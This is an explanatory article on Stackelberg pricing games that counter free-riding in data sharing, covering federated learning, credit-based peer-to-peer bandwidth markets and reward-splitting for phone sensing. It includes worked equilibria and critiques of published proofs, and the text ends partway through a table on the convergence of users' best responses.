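# Stackelberg Pricing Games Against Free-Riding in Shared-Data Systems

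## Free-riding on shared data, and how a leader–follower game is solved

A Stackelberg pricing game is a mathematical model in which a leader commits to a price or payment rule, and one or more followers see it and then choose how much to supply or buy. It is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described a market of this kind in 1934. Computer scientists and economists have since used such games to counter free-riding in systems where people share data. Free-riding means using data that others supply while contributing little, nothing, or data of low quality. These systems include networks of home computers that pass video to one another, groups of phone users who report traffic or air pollution, markets for data sets, and federated learning, in which many owners train a shared model by sending model updates while keeping their data to themselves. The producer supplies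 the data, or the effort behind them, and the consumer uses and pays for them.

### Why shared data invite free-riding

Data are what economists call a non-rival good. Any number of firms can train software on the same million labelled images without leaving fewer for the others, as Jones and Tonetti (2019) explain in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. Producing the first copy still takes resources. In federated learning, participants use computing power and bandwidth and run some risk to their privacy, according to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025) in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*. Further copies cost almost nothing, and *Equilibrium Selection in Data Markets* (2020) identifies free-riding as a common consequence.

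Suppose ten participants pool their data, each unit of quality in the pool is worth 4 to every participant, and supplying quality q costs the supplier q². A participant who considers only its own benefit supplies quality until the next unit would cost more than 4, which happens at q = 2. The pool then holds 20 units, and each participant gets a net benefit of 4 × 20 − 4 = 76. If all ten considered the benefit to the others as well, each would supply 20, the pool would hold 200, and each would get 800 − 400 = 400. But a single participant who then dropped back to 2 would get 4 × 182 − 4 = 724. Everyone has the same incentive to free-ride, so without some reward or penalty the group falls back to 76 each.

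Although data are non-rival, owners can exclude others by encrypting data or keeping them on their own machines. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data because they fear a competitor will use them to displace the owner. Owners can charge for data only because they can exclude people who don't pay. Some people contribute even when they could free-ride. *A Survey on Data Pricing* (2020) cites Wikipedia and open-source software, to which some people contribute to show their skills to employers. The games in this literature mostly leave out such motives and assume that participants care only about their own payoff.

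A separate problem is that the consumer often cannot judge the quality of the data. The producer knows how carefully it gathered the data, but the consumer sees at most the result. *Incentive Mechanisms for Participatory Sensing* (Restuccia, Das and Payton, 2015), a survey of schemes that reward people for collecting data with their phones, gives the example of Waze, a navigation app that awards points for traffic reports. Freely available software lets a phone report a false position, so a scheme that rewards the number of reports also rewards false ones. Attackers once made Waze show a traffic jam that did not exist.

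### Von Stackelberg's model and the terms it needs

Von Stackelberg studied a market in which two firms sell the same product. In Augustin Cournot's older model, both firms choose their quantities at the same time. Von Stackelberg let one firm choose first and the other choose after seeing that quantity. In *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, Wako and Ohta solve a version in which the market price falls by one for every extra unit sold. Let m be the highest price any buyer would pay, minus the cost of producing a unit. The leader then produces m/2 and the follower m/4, for profits of m²/8 and m²/16. If they had chosen at the same time, each would have earned m²/9, so choosing in sequence helps the leader and hurts the follower.

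Von Stackelberg doubted that this could last. Wako and Ohta report that he expected the follower, which earns less, to try again for the lead sooner or later. Later economists argued that investments a firm cannot take back, such as a factory, could keep a leader in place. In a data system, the design usually determines who leads, because a platform or a buyer posts a price and the participants react to it, but it less often determines whether anything holds the leader to that price.

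A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to the choice that is best for it given that the followers will respond optimally, and the followers respond that way. The usual way to find a Stackelberg equilibrium is backward induction, which means solving the last mover's problem first and then substituting the solution into the previous mover's problem.

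### One consumer and one producer

Take a consumer to whom each unit of data quality is worth v. It announces a price p per unit of quality. A producer sees the price and chooses a quality q, at a cost of λq², where λ (lambda) measures how fast the cost climbs. The payoffs are

consumer: vq − pq

producer: pq − λq²

The producer moves last, so its problem comes first. One more unit of quality brings it p and costs it 2λq. It stops where the two are equal:

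q = p/(2λ)

The consumer can work this out too. It puts the producer's answer into its own payoff, which becomes (v − p) × p/(2λ) and depends on the price alone. The slope of that expression is zero at

p = v/2

and the quality that follows is v/(4λ). With v = 4 and λ = 1, the price is 2 and the quality 1. Other prices would have given these results:

| Price | Quality supplied | Consumer's payoff | Producer's payoff | Total |
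|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The efficient quality, which gives the highest total, is 2. The consumer does not pay enough to get it, because a higher price applies to every unit, not only the additional ones. It therefore sets the price at half of what each unit of quality is worth to it. The markdown is the difference between the value of one more unit and the price its producer receives, here 4 − 2 = 2. In this example the markdown always reduces the possible gain by a quarter, whatever v and λ are. A broker between the two would add its own markdown.

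The loss comes from the single price per unit, not from the order of moves. The consumer could instead offer a lump sum of slightly more than 4 for a quality of 2 and nothing for anything less. The producer would accept, the quality would be efficient, and the consumer would get almost all of the gain of 4. But to make this offer, the consumer must know the producer's cost parameter λ, which producers have reason to misstate.

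Both kinds of offer also require the consumer to measure quality. If the consumer can only count records and pays 2 for the delivery whatever its quality, the producer does best by supplying the cheapest records it can find, which in the model have zero quality.

### Checking a proposed equilibrium

Setting the slopes to zero gives a candidate solution, which can still be wrong for several reasons. The checks for these problems also apply to the larger games in later sections.

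- Concavity. A zero slope marks a maximum only if the payoff curve bends downward there, and a curve that bends downward everywhere has no other peak. The producer's payoff has second derivative −2λ and passes. For the consumer, the payoff to test is the one with the producer's response already in it, whose second derivative is −1/λ. With q treated as a constant, the consumer's payoff is a straight line in p and has no peak at all.
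- No gain for a follower from deviating. At a price of 2 the producer's payoff equals 1 − (q − 1)², so every quality other than 1 leaves it with less.
- No better price for the leader once the followers re-optimise. With the producer's response included, the consumer's payoff equals 2 − (p − 2)²/2, and every price other than 2 leaves it with less.
- Participation. Each player must do at least as well inside the system as outside it. If both can get zero elsewhere, payoffs of 2 and 1 are enough. Suppose, though, that the producer also had to spend 1.5 on equipment before it could supply anything. At a price of 2 it would stay away, and the consumer would have to raise the price to about 2.45, which is the lowest that covers the equipment. The consumer would still earn about 1.9.
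- Uniqueness. If each price leads to exactly one response, the leader can predict what it will get, which is the reason Restuccia and colleagues give for caring about the matter. Several followers may have more than one equilibrium among themselves at the same price. A single follower may be indifferent between two responses, and modellers then commonly assume that it picks the one the leader prefers. A good deal can hang on that assumption. In an example in *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (2022), the leader earns 4.5 because an indifferent follower stays in the game, against 0 in the equilibrium without commitment.
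- Dynamic stability. After a disturbance, play should find its way back.

The last of these, stability, depends on how players adjust when they are away from a point, while the others compare payoffs at that point. Suppose the price stays at 2 and each round the producer changes its quality by s times the slope of its payoff, 2 − 2q. Each round then multiplies the producer's distance from the equilibrium quality by 1 − 2s. With s = 0.25, the distance halves every round. With s = 1, the producer jumps from one side of the equilibrium to the other forever, and with a larger s the swings grow. The equilibrium is the same in all three cases and passes every other check. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) gives general conditions under which players who learn by small steps settle at a Stackelberg equilibrium. Many of these conditions are hard to verify without already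 knowing where the equilibrium is.

### Why the equilibrium depends on commitment

At the Stackelberg equilibrium, the consumer pays 2 for a quality of 1 and keeps 2. If the consumer could choose its price again with quality fixed at 1, it would pay nothing and keep 4. A price of 2 and a quality of 1 are therefore not a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both players choose at once. The only Nash equilibrium of that game is a price of 0 and a quality of 0, because the consumer prefers to pay nothing whenever quality is positive, and the producer supplies nothing when the price is 0.

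Surveys of incentive schemes often blur this distinction. Restuccia and colleagues call a Stackelberg equilibrium stable because "no player has an incentive to make a unilateral change". Ten years later, Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya define equilibrium in general as a state in which no player can benefit from changing its strategy alone, and list the Stackelberg equilibrium as one of the two most common kinds. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2021) calls the result of backward induction the Nash solution. The mistake also appears in formal definitions. *Meta-Computing Enhanced Federated Learning in IIoT* (2025), which models a server that rewards industrial devices for training, compares the server's reward with other rewards while keeping the device's response fixed. In the small example above, the equilibrium price would fail that test, as would every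 other price above zero.

The correct condition treats the two sides differently. Write BR(p) for the follower's best response to the price p. A price p and a quality q form a Stackelberg equilibrium if

follower's payoff at (p, q) ≥ follower's payoff at (p, q′), for every other quality q′

leader's payoff at (p, BR(p)) ≥ leader's payoff at (p′, BR(p′)), for every other price p′

with q = BR(p). The follower compares qualities at a fixed price. The leader compares prices, each with the quality it would call forth. *Incentive Stackelberg Mean-payoff Games* (2015) has the matter right in a single clause: no player except the leader may gain by deviating. The same work proves that the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, and here it gets 2 instead of 0.

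The surveys are correct if the follower's strategy is a complete plan, "for any price p, supply p/(2λ)", rather than the single quality of 1. If the consumer then cuts its price to zero, the producer supplies zero quality, so the consumer does not gain from the cut. Together, the price and the plan form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the consumer moves first. This equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that the plans remain best responses from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. In a comment on the English translation of von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010), the economist Eric Maskin credits the 1934 model with anticipating subgame perfection by many years. But this reading assumes that the price cannot change once the producer has acted, and anyone who believes that neither side can ever gain by changing its choice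 alone has no reason to check this assumption.

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that the model requires the leader's commitment to be absolute and the follower to see it before moving. In his example, the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. Up gives the leader one more than Down whatever the follower does, so without commitment the leader plays Up, the follower's best reply is Left, and each gets 1. If the leader can bind itself to Down, the follower's best reply becomes Right, and the leader gets 2. Announcing Down without being bound to it doesn't work, because the leader could switch to Up and get 3 once the follower had chosen Right. The follower foresees this and chooses Left.

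### Refusal to pay after delivery

The same reasoning applies to a consumer that can refuse to pay once it has the data. This adds a third stage to the example, and backward induction now starts there. The consumer keeps pq by refusing, so it refuses. The producer foresees this, so its payoff from supplying quality q is −λq², which is highest at q = 0. It supplies nothing, and both earn nothing. The consumer would have earned 2 if it had been unable to refuse. A data seller faces a similar temptation, because after a sale it still has the data and can sell them to the buyer's rival.

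Payment in advance gives the producer an incentive to cheat instead. Once paid for a quality of 1, it does best to supply zero. *Reputation-based Incentive Protocols in Crowdsourcing Applications* (2011) describes both problems on websites where people post tasks for strangers to solve. Workers who are paid first have an incentive to make no effort, and requesters who pay afterwards have an incentive to lie about whether the work succeeded, a lie that is hard to expose unless someone else can verify the work.

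Repeated dealing can supply the missing commitment. *Stackelberg games with the third party* (2024) considers a leader that announces one strategy and then secretly departs from it. It derives a condition that deters this, which is that the leader must earn no more over the whole game by defecting than by keeping its word. In the example, suppose that one refusal by the consumer ends all further supply. Refusing yields 4 once and paying yields 2 each time, so paying in two deals earns as much as refusing in one. But the threat of losing supply fails if both sides know which deal is the last. The consumer will refuse to pay in that deal whatever has happened before, so the producer withholds its data. The consumer then has nothing to lose by refusing in the deal before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal. If instead each deal is followed by another with probability δ (delta),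 paying every time yields an expected total of 2/(1 − δ), which reaches 4 when δ is one half. If δ is lower, the consumer does better by taking the data and refusing to pay.

A leader may also be able to commit partially. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) models leaders that can rule out some of their actions without committing to a single one, and includes von Stackelberg's and Cournot's games as special cases. Its main lesson is that the form of a commitment matters more than the amount. Suppose the consumer deposits 1 per unit of quality with a third party, who pays it out on delivery. The consumer can still refuse to pay the rest, so the producer expects only 1 per unit and supplies a quality of 0.5, which leaves the consumer with 1.5. A deposit of 2 per unit restores the full equilibrium. If the consumer instead promised never to pay more than 2 per unit, that would also be a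 commitment, but the producer would still expect no payment and supply nothing.

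## Peers who pay credits for upload bandwidth

In a peer-to-peer network, users' own computers, called peers, store files and send them to one another. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, measured how many peers contribute to Gnutella, a file-sharing network with no central server. They recorded its messages for 24 hours in August 2000. Of the 33,335 peers they counted, 66% shared no files, and the top 1% supplied 37% of the files. Of the peers that did share files, 63% never answered a search request. The number of files a peer offered was almost unrelated to the number of requests it answered. The busiest peer, for example, answered 3,436 requests but offered only 695 files.

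Gnutella concealed who had sent a search, so Adar and Huberman could not count downloads, and some of the peers that shared nothing may also have downloaded little. Still, free-riding seems to have grown. In *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, Feldman and Chuang cite a later measurement that put free-riders at 85% of Gnutella users in 2005.

Requiring people to upload does not ensure quality. Adar and Huberman recall that dial-up bulletin boards made users upload files before downloading any, and that users responded by uploading bad artwork and randomly generated text. One remedy they suggest is a market in which peers buy and sell computer resources.

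### Limits of tit-for-tat

BitTorrent, a later file-sharing system, relies on barter. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues describe the rule in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* Every ten seconds, a peer picks the peers that have recently sent it data fastest and sends data to them in return. It also sends data to a few peers chosen at random so that newcomers, who have nothing to trade, can get started.

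Both parts of the rule allow free-riding. Fast peers send their partners far more than they need to. In the model that Piatek and colleagues built from measured connection speeds, a peer sending each partner 100 kilobytes per second could cut this to 15, and its chance of getting data back would fall by only about one percentage point. They wrote a client program that gives each partner just enough to keep it sending and uses the saved bandwidth for additional partners. In 114 real swarms (groups of BitTorrent peers exchanging one file), its median download was 1.72 times as fast as that of an ordinary client with the same upload limit.

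Sirivianos, Park and colleagues, in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, went further and uploaded nothing. Their client connects to every peer it can find and lives on the random gifts and on peers that already have the whole file. It beat an ordinary client in 12 of 15 public swarms, though they ran each comparison only once. They also set up their own swarms of about 300 downloaders and varied the share of free-riders:

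| Free-riders | Their average download time | Average time of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 s |
| 10% | 823 s | 872 s |
| 40% | 1,299 s | 1,290 s |
| 60% | 1,720 s | 1,581 s |

Peers benefit from free-riding only while most others upload, and everyone's downloads slow as it spreads. In *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, Locher, Moore and colleagues downloaded entire files with a client that never contributed real data.

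Barter also fails, even among honest peers, when no two of them want each other's data. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of three peers, where A wants data from B, B from C, and C from A. With credits, A can serve C and spend the credits it earns at B.

### A price for bandwidth

Kang and Wu (2014), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Heterogeneous Peer-to-Peer Networks*, propose credits of this kind for video streaming among computers and phones. A peer earns credits when it uploads and pays credits when it downloads. Each sale is a Stackelberg game in which the producer leads. The uploader sets one price μ (mu) per unit of bandwidth, the same for everyone, and each downloader then chooses how much bandwidth x to buy. Write c for a downloader's credits, d for the most bandwidth its connection can receive, and u for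 the bandwidth the uploader has to sell. The payoffs are

downloader: c·log₂(1 + x/d) − μx, with x between 0 and d

uploader: μ × total bandwidth sold, with total sales of at most u

The logarithm is 0 when the downloader gets no bandwidth and 1 when it gets all it can use, so a stream at full speed is worth c credits to a peer that holds c credits. This is a strong assumption, because it makes the same film worth twice as much to a peer with twice the credits.

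Backward induction starts with the downloaders. One more unit of bandwidth is worth c/((d + x) ln 2) to a downloader that already has x. This value falls as x rises, from c/(d ln 2) at the first unit to half as much at the last, so the payoff curve bends downward and has a single peak. The downloader buys until the next unit is worth no more than the price, which gives a rule in three parts:

- If μ is above c/(d ln 2), it buys nothing.
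- If μ is between c/(2d ln 2) and c/(d ln 2), it buys x = c/(μ ln 2) − d.
- If μ is c/(2d ln 2) or less, it buys the full d.

At any price, a peer with more credits buys at least as much bandwidth as one with the same connection and fewer credits. If two peers have equal credits, the one with the slower connection starts buying at a higher price. Kang and Wu intend this because phones tend to have slower connections, and the same bandwidth brings a phone closer to full speed.

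The rule also determines how revenue responds to the price. A downloader that buys part of its capacity spends μx = c/ln 2 − μd, which rises when the price falls. A downloader that already buys its full capacity spends μd, which falls with the price. A small price cut therefore raises revenue only if the partial buyers have more total capacity than the full buyers.

Kang and Wu's own example has four downloaders with a capacity of 150 each and credits of 100, 150, 200 and 250. Suppose the uploader has 300 units to sell. To find the price that sells them all, one guesses which part of the rule applies to each peer, solves for the price and checks the guess. If the richest peer buys its full 150, the next two buy part of their capacity and the poorest buys nothing, total demand is

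150 + (150 + 200)/(μ ln 2) − 300

Setting this equal to 300 gives μ = 350/(450 ln 2), or about 1.122. The guess is consistent with the limits in the table.

| Credits | Buys nothing above | Buys its full 150 up to | Purchase at 1.122 | Credits paid | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 150 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 43 | 48 | 102 |
| 200 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 107 | 120 | 80 |
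| 250 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 150 | 168 | 82 |

The uploader earns about 337 credits. A higher price would not earn more, because at every price between 1.122 and 2.40 the partial buyers have more capacity than the full buyers, so lowering the price adds revenue. Below 1.122, the uploader would have to sell more bandwidth than it has. The outcome is also efficient by the peers' own valuations, since moving a unit from one peer to another would not raise the total. The two partial buyers value another unit at exactly 1.122, the poorest peer values its first unit at less, and the richest can use no more.

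### Finding the price in a running network

Kang and Wu describe two ways to reach this price. In the direct implementation, downloaders send the uploader their credits and capacities. The uploader sorts the downloaders by c/d, calculates the price and announces it, and the downloaders reply with their purchases. In the bargaining implementation, the uploader starts with a price so high that nobody buys. It then lowers the price in small steps, asking after each step how much everyone wants, until demand matches its bandwidth. They recommend the direct version for video, where delay matters, and the bargaining version for phones, because each of its rounds needs only an addition and a comparison.

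Kang and Wu tested the bargaining version with an uploader offering 2 megabits per second and four peers that joined 20 seconds apart. The peers had capacities of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 megabits per second and credits of 400, 300, 200 and 100. The first peer initially received all 2 megabits per second, and each arrival reduced the shares of those already there. Once all four were present, their shares were 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 megabits per second. When peers left one by one, the remaining peers returned to the same shares as before. With Kang and Wu's price step of 0.01, moving from the starting price of 288.5 to the four-peer price of about 206 takes more than 8,000 rounds of announcements and replies.

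The shares are proportional to both credits and capacity, because every peer in the test has the same ratio of credits to capacity, 200. Kang and Wu take the result as evidence that the scheme rewards contribution, but a scheme that gave more to faster connections could produce the same shares. In the example with equal capacities, connection speed can't explain the differences, and peers with more credits do get more.

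All these cases have a single uploader. If several uploaders hold the same video, Kang and Wu suggest that a new downloader pick the cheapest, though they acknowledge that its arrival may raise that uploader's price. Under the demand rule, a downloader spends at most c/(2 ln 2), or 72% of its credits, on one purchase. But if it bought from two uploaders at once and each based its price on the downloader's full balance, it could owe 144% of its credits.

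### Errors in the equilibrium proofs

Kang and Wu state that their Stackelberg equilibrium is unique, that the best price always sells all the bandwidth, and that the outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing. Their demand rule is correct, but these three claims do not hold in general.

Their definition of equilibrium has the same fault as the one in *Meta-Computing Enhanced Federated Learning in IIoT*: it compares prices while holding the downloaders' purchases fixed. If 300 units are sold whatever the price, a price of 1.122 earns 337 credits, a price of 10 earns 3,000, and a price of 100 earns 30,000, so no finite price satisfies the condition. They calculated their price correctly, by substituting the demand rule into the uploader's revenue, but they claim in their proof that it satisfies this condition.

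Kang and Wu's more important claim, that the best price always sells all of the uploader's bandwidth, fails in a simple case. Suppose an uploader has 1.5 units to sell to two peers, who can each download at most 1 unit. One peer has 10 credits and the other has 1. Kang and Wu's formula gives a price of about 0.96 credits per unit. At that price, the richer peer buys 1 unit, the poorer peer buys the remaining half unit, and the uploader earns 1.4 credits. But the richer peer would buy a full unit at any price up to 7.2, so the uploader could earn about five times as much by charging 7.2 and leaving half a unit unsold.

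Kang and Wu consider this possibility but reject it because of an error in their proof. They compare the 7.2 with the revenue from selling all the bandwidth to the rich peer alone, using a formula that holds only if the uploader has no more bandwidth than that peer can receive. The formula gives 8.7 here, but it assumes that the peer buys 1.5 units when it can receive only 1.

The same thing happens in their own four-peer example once the uploader has more to sell. They conclude from that example that the uploader does best only when it sells everything. With 400 units, selling out takes a price of 0.90 and earns 361 credits. A price of 0.96 sells only 375 units but also earns 361, so the best price is not unique. With 550 units, selling out earns 317, while a price of 0.96 still earns 361. By then the full buyers have more capacity than the partial buyers, and each further price cut reduces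 the uploader's revenue.

Pareto-optimality fails along with the sell-out claim. In the example with two peers, half a unit goes unused although the poor peer would pay up to 1.44 per unit for some of it. A separate sale to that peer would benefit both sides, but the single price rules it out. The bargaining procedure reaches the price that sells everything, but a self-interested uploader would stop lowering its price at 7.2.

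### Downloaders who understate their credits

The direct implementation relies on downloaders to report their own credits and capacities, and Kang and Wu warn that some may lie. They suggest that a peer might underreport its capacity to raise its c/d and thus its priority. In their model this does not always help. If the poorest of the four peers reports a capacity of 75 instead of 150, the uploader expects it to buy and raises the price to 1.22. The peer's actual price limit is still 0.96, so it buys nothing. The other three pay more per unit, and the uploader has 43 units left unsold.

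A rich peer can gain by understating its credits. If the peer with 250 credits reports 200, the uploader sets the price at 1.058 instead of 1.122. To stay consistent with its report, the peer buys what a peer with 200 credits would buy, 123 units instead of 150. It pays 130 credits instead of 168, and its payoff, calculated with its true credits, rises from 81.7 to 85.8. The uploader's revenue falls from 337 to 317. The peer gains because a large buyer that holds back part of its demand lowers the price of everything it still buys, so the gain shrinks when there are many buyers of similar size.

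Checking balances would expose the peer's lie in the direct implementation. Peers don't report balances in the bargaining implementation, but the peer can get the same result by requesting, at each price, what a peer with 200 credits would request. No record could expose this, because the peer makes no false statement about its balance. The same difficulty arises when producers misreport their costs.

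### Leaving and rejoining for new credits

A newcomer has not yet earned anything, so Kang and Wu give each peer some credits when it joins, for example 100. After the sale of 300 units, even the two richest of the four buyers have only 80 and 82 credits left. If peers can create new identities freely, every buyer would do better to leave and return under a new name. Once all four have done so, each has 100 credits, the price for the same 300 units is about 0.64, and each buys 75. The network then no longer treats those who contributed differently from those who didn't. Uploading still brings in more credits than rejoining, since the uploader earned 337 in a single sale, but a peer satisfied with what 100 credits buy can keep rejoining and never upload.

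BitTorrent peers can use a weaker version of the same trick. Some clients avoid giving random free uploads to peers that have given little in return, but a peer can erase that record by reconnecting under another identifier. Piatek and colleagues expected reconnecting to help cheaters. But when Sirivianos and colleagues tested a form of it in swarms where 10% of the peers were free-riders, the free-riders that reconnected finished in 852 seconds, compared with 823 for those that did not. They suspect that the constant reconnecting kept cooperative peers from finding one another and slowed the whole swarm. In a credit system, a peer that took a new identity would get new credits as well as a clean record.

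Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyse the general problem using a model in which strangers meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Everyone can look up how each identity has behaved, anyone can take a new identity for free, and players occasionally make mistakes. People can then sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a reputation, and Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement sustains substantially more in a large population. Free starting credits instead reward newcomers for being new. Starting everyone at zero would end the abuse, but a newcomer with no credits and no data would have nothing to sell and, under the demand rule, would buy nothing at any positive price.

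A network could keep people from collecting starting credits repeatedly by charging an entry fee worth at least as much as the credits, though Friedman and Resnick note that fees exclude people who would gain only a little from the system. They also propose that a trusted issuer give each person a single identifier, without recording the person's real name with it. The network could then give starting credits only once per person.

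Feldman, Lai and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs no such issuer. They simulated peers that decide whether to help strangers, with free-riders that changed identity after every transaction. Cooperation collapsed when peers always helped strangers. Refusing all strangers worked if peers could look up how others had behaved towards everyone, but failed if each knew only its own past dealings, because then no peer helped first. The most reliable policy was to help strangers in proportion to how much recent strangers had given back, which worked unless turnover was very high. A credit network could copy this policy by lowering the starting credits whenever recent newcomers had spent theirs and left.

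### Polluted data

The downloader's payoff in Kang and Wu's game depends only on how much bandwidth it receives, so a peer earns as many credits for sending corrupted data as for sending the requested file. *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, by Liang, Kumar and colleagues, describes deliberately flooding a network with damaged copies as a way to fight the sharing of copyrighted works. Kang and Wu caution that credits could worsen the problem, because peers that earn by uploading will pass on damaged pieces more eagerly. They conclude that their scheme needs a separate system to identify malicious peers.

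BitTorrent already has a partial solution for files that exist in advance. The file that starts a download contains a fingerprint of each block, which is a short code computed from the block's contents, and the downloader can check each block it receives against its fingerprint. If peers paid credits only after this check, sending garbage would earn nothing. The check works only if the fingerprints come from an honest source, and it detects altered blocks but not a film that was worthless to begin with.

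### Why a peer would upload

Kang and Wu's game starts after the downloaders have their credits and the uploader has set its bandwidth aside. The equilibrium determines how that bandwidth is divided, but not whether a peer would choose to provide it, which is the decision that matters for free-riding. Their numerical examples all start from fixed credits too, so no peer makes that choice in them.

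Peers are supposed to upload because the credits they earn let them buy more in later rounds. The demand rule supports this up to a point, since the peer with 100 credits gets nothing and the peer with 250 gets all it can use. But whether uploading is worthwhile also depends on its cost, which the uploader's payoff leaves out. Kang and Wu expect phone users to be more selfish because mobile data is expensive. If sending each unit cost the uploader in the four-peer example the equivalent of 1.2 credits, it would lose on every unit sold at the price of 1.122. Its best price would then be about 1.61, at which it would sell only 103 of its 300 units.

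Peers must also have a reason to earn credits. Credits buy only future downloads, so a peer that wants to watch one film and starts with enough credits for it has no reason to upload.

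## Phone users who split a fixed reward for sensing

Kang and Wu's game divides bandwidth that an uploader has already set aside. In phone sensing, the amount supplied is itself what the players choose. A platform wants readings from many phones, for example to map noise or traffic, and the phones' owners pay for them in battery, computing power and privacy. In 2012, Yang, Xue and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing to Smartphones*, modelled the platform as a leader that announces a total reward R for one sensing task. Each user then chooses how many hours t to spend on the task and receives a share of R equal to its share of everyone's hours. The platform is the consumer of the data, and the users are the producers. Their payoffs are

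user: R × t/T − κt

platform: λ log(1 + sum over users of log(1 + t)) − R

T is the total number of hours, and κ (kappa) is the user's cost per hour, which differs between users. The parameter λ now measures how much the platform values data. The inner logarithm makes each additional hour from the same user worth less than the last, and the outer one makes each additional user worth less.

### How long each user works

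Backward induction starts with the users. Write s for the hours that all the others work. One more hour brings a user Rs/(s + t)², which is less than the average hourly pay R/T, because the extra hour also lowers the pay for the hours the user already works. The user stops when the next hour would earn no more than it costs:

t = √(Rs/κ) − s

If R is κs or less, this is zero or negative and the user stays out. When somebody else works, the payoff curve bends downward, so each user has exactly one best response. If nobody else works, a user has no best response, because any positive time earns the whole reward and a shorter time always costs less.

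Each user's cost rises linearly with sensing time, so a user offered a fixed hourly wage above their hourly cost would work without limit. Splitting a fixed reward prevents this because hourly pay falls as the users' total hours rise.

### Who takes part

Write w for the hourly pay R/T. The stopping condition then says that a user's share of the hours is 1 − κ/w. The shares of the m users who take part must add up to one, which gives

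w = (sum of the participants' hourly costs)/(m − 1)

A user has a positive share only if their cost is below the hourly pay, w. To find the participants, Yang and colleagues sort users from lowest to highest cost and start with the first two. They add the next user as long as that user's cost is below the hourly pay of those already included. The first two always take part, because their hourly pay would be the sum of their costs, which exceeds either cost.

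Four users with costs of 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 per hour can share a reward of 90. If only the first two took part, they would earn 2.5 per hour, so the third joins and hourly pay falls to 4.5/2 = 2.25. The fourth stays out because that is less than their cost. The total sensing time is 90/2.25 = 40 hours.

| Cost per hour | Hours | Share of reward | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 56% | 50 | 27.8 |
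| 1.5 | 13.3 | 33% | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 11% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

For the first row, the other users work 17.8 hours in total, and √(90 × 17.8) − 17.8 = 22.2, which matches the table. The fourth user would earn at most 2.25 for an hour of sensing that costs them 5.

Yang and colleagues prove that this Nash equilibrium is the only one for a given reward. An equilibrium needs at least two participants, because with none, anyone could claim the whole reward for a moment's work, and a single participant would always gain by working less. With two or more, the formulas above determine everyone's hours, and any user left out whose costs were no higher than a participant's would gain by joining.

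The reward R is not in the formula for w or the rule for taking part. Doubling it to 180 would double everyone's hours and leave hourly pay at 2.25, so no reward is large enough to attract the fourth user. A larger reward only buys more time from the same people, which is of little use for a noise map that needs phones in many places. If 1,000 users had costs spaced evenly from 1 to 5, only the 23 with the lowest costs would take part.

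### The platform's choice of reward

Each user's hours are proportional to R, so the platform can write its own payoff as a function of R alone. That function is zero when R is zero, curves downward everywhere and eventually falls without limit, so it has a single peak, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving an interval.

With natural logarithms, the best reward for the four users is 90 when λ is about 283. When λ is 10, the best reward is about 4.5, which buys two hours of sensing in total. When λ is below 2.25, even the first unit of reward brings the platform less than it costs, so the unique best reward is zero and the platform collects no data.

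The platform must know the users' costs to calculate the best reward. *Incentive Mechanisms for Crowdsensing*, the 2015 journal version by Yang, Xue and colleagues, assumes that the platform can learn the distribution of costs from past data. It also assumes that all sensing time is equally valuable, and it warns that the results do not carry over directly to non-linear costs. For tasks that divide into small pieces, Yang, Xue and colleagues propose an auction in which users gain nothing by misstating their costs.

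The 2012 simulations used 100 to 1,000 users, with costs drawn uniformly between 1 and a maximum that was varied from 1 to 10. Finding the users' equilibrium took less than half a millisecond. Everyone took part when costs were equal, and fewer did as costs spread out. Adding users raised the platform's payoff by diminishing amounts, while a wider range of costs lowered it. In the journal version, the best reward also rose with the number of users before levelling off. A user picked at random earned less as the number of users grew. With n identical users and a total reward of R, each earns a profit of R/n² under the formulas, so 1,000 users would together keep a thousandth of the reward as profit and spend the rest on sensing.

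These profits depend on users working the hours they promise. In the procedure Yang and colleagues describe, users submit their planned hours, the platform pays them, and then they collect data. Once paid, a user does best to collect none, like the producer paid in advance in the earlier example.

### Whether users reach the equilibrium

Users who adjust to one another may never reach an equilibrium, even if it is unique, though Yang and colleagues write that uniqueness guarantees that users will choose it.

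Suppose n identical users see how long the others worked in the last round and all re-optimise at once. If they all start the same small amount above the equilibrium, each round multiplies that deviation by (2 − n)/2. This factor is the slope of the best-response formula at the equilibrium, (2 − n)/(2(n − 1)), times n − 1, because the n − 1 other users all deviate by the same amount.

| Identical users | Factor per round | Small common deviation |
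|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | disappears almost at once |
| 3 | −0.5 | halves and changes sign |
| 4 | −1 | changes sign and stays about the same size |
| 5 | −1.5 | grows by half and changes sign |
| 10 | −4 | quadruples and changes sign |

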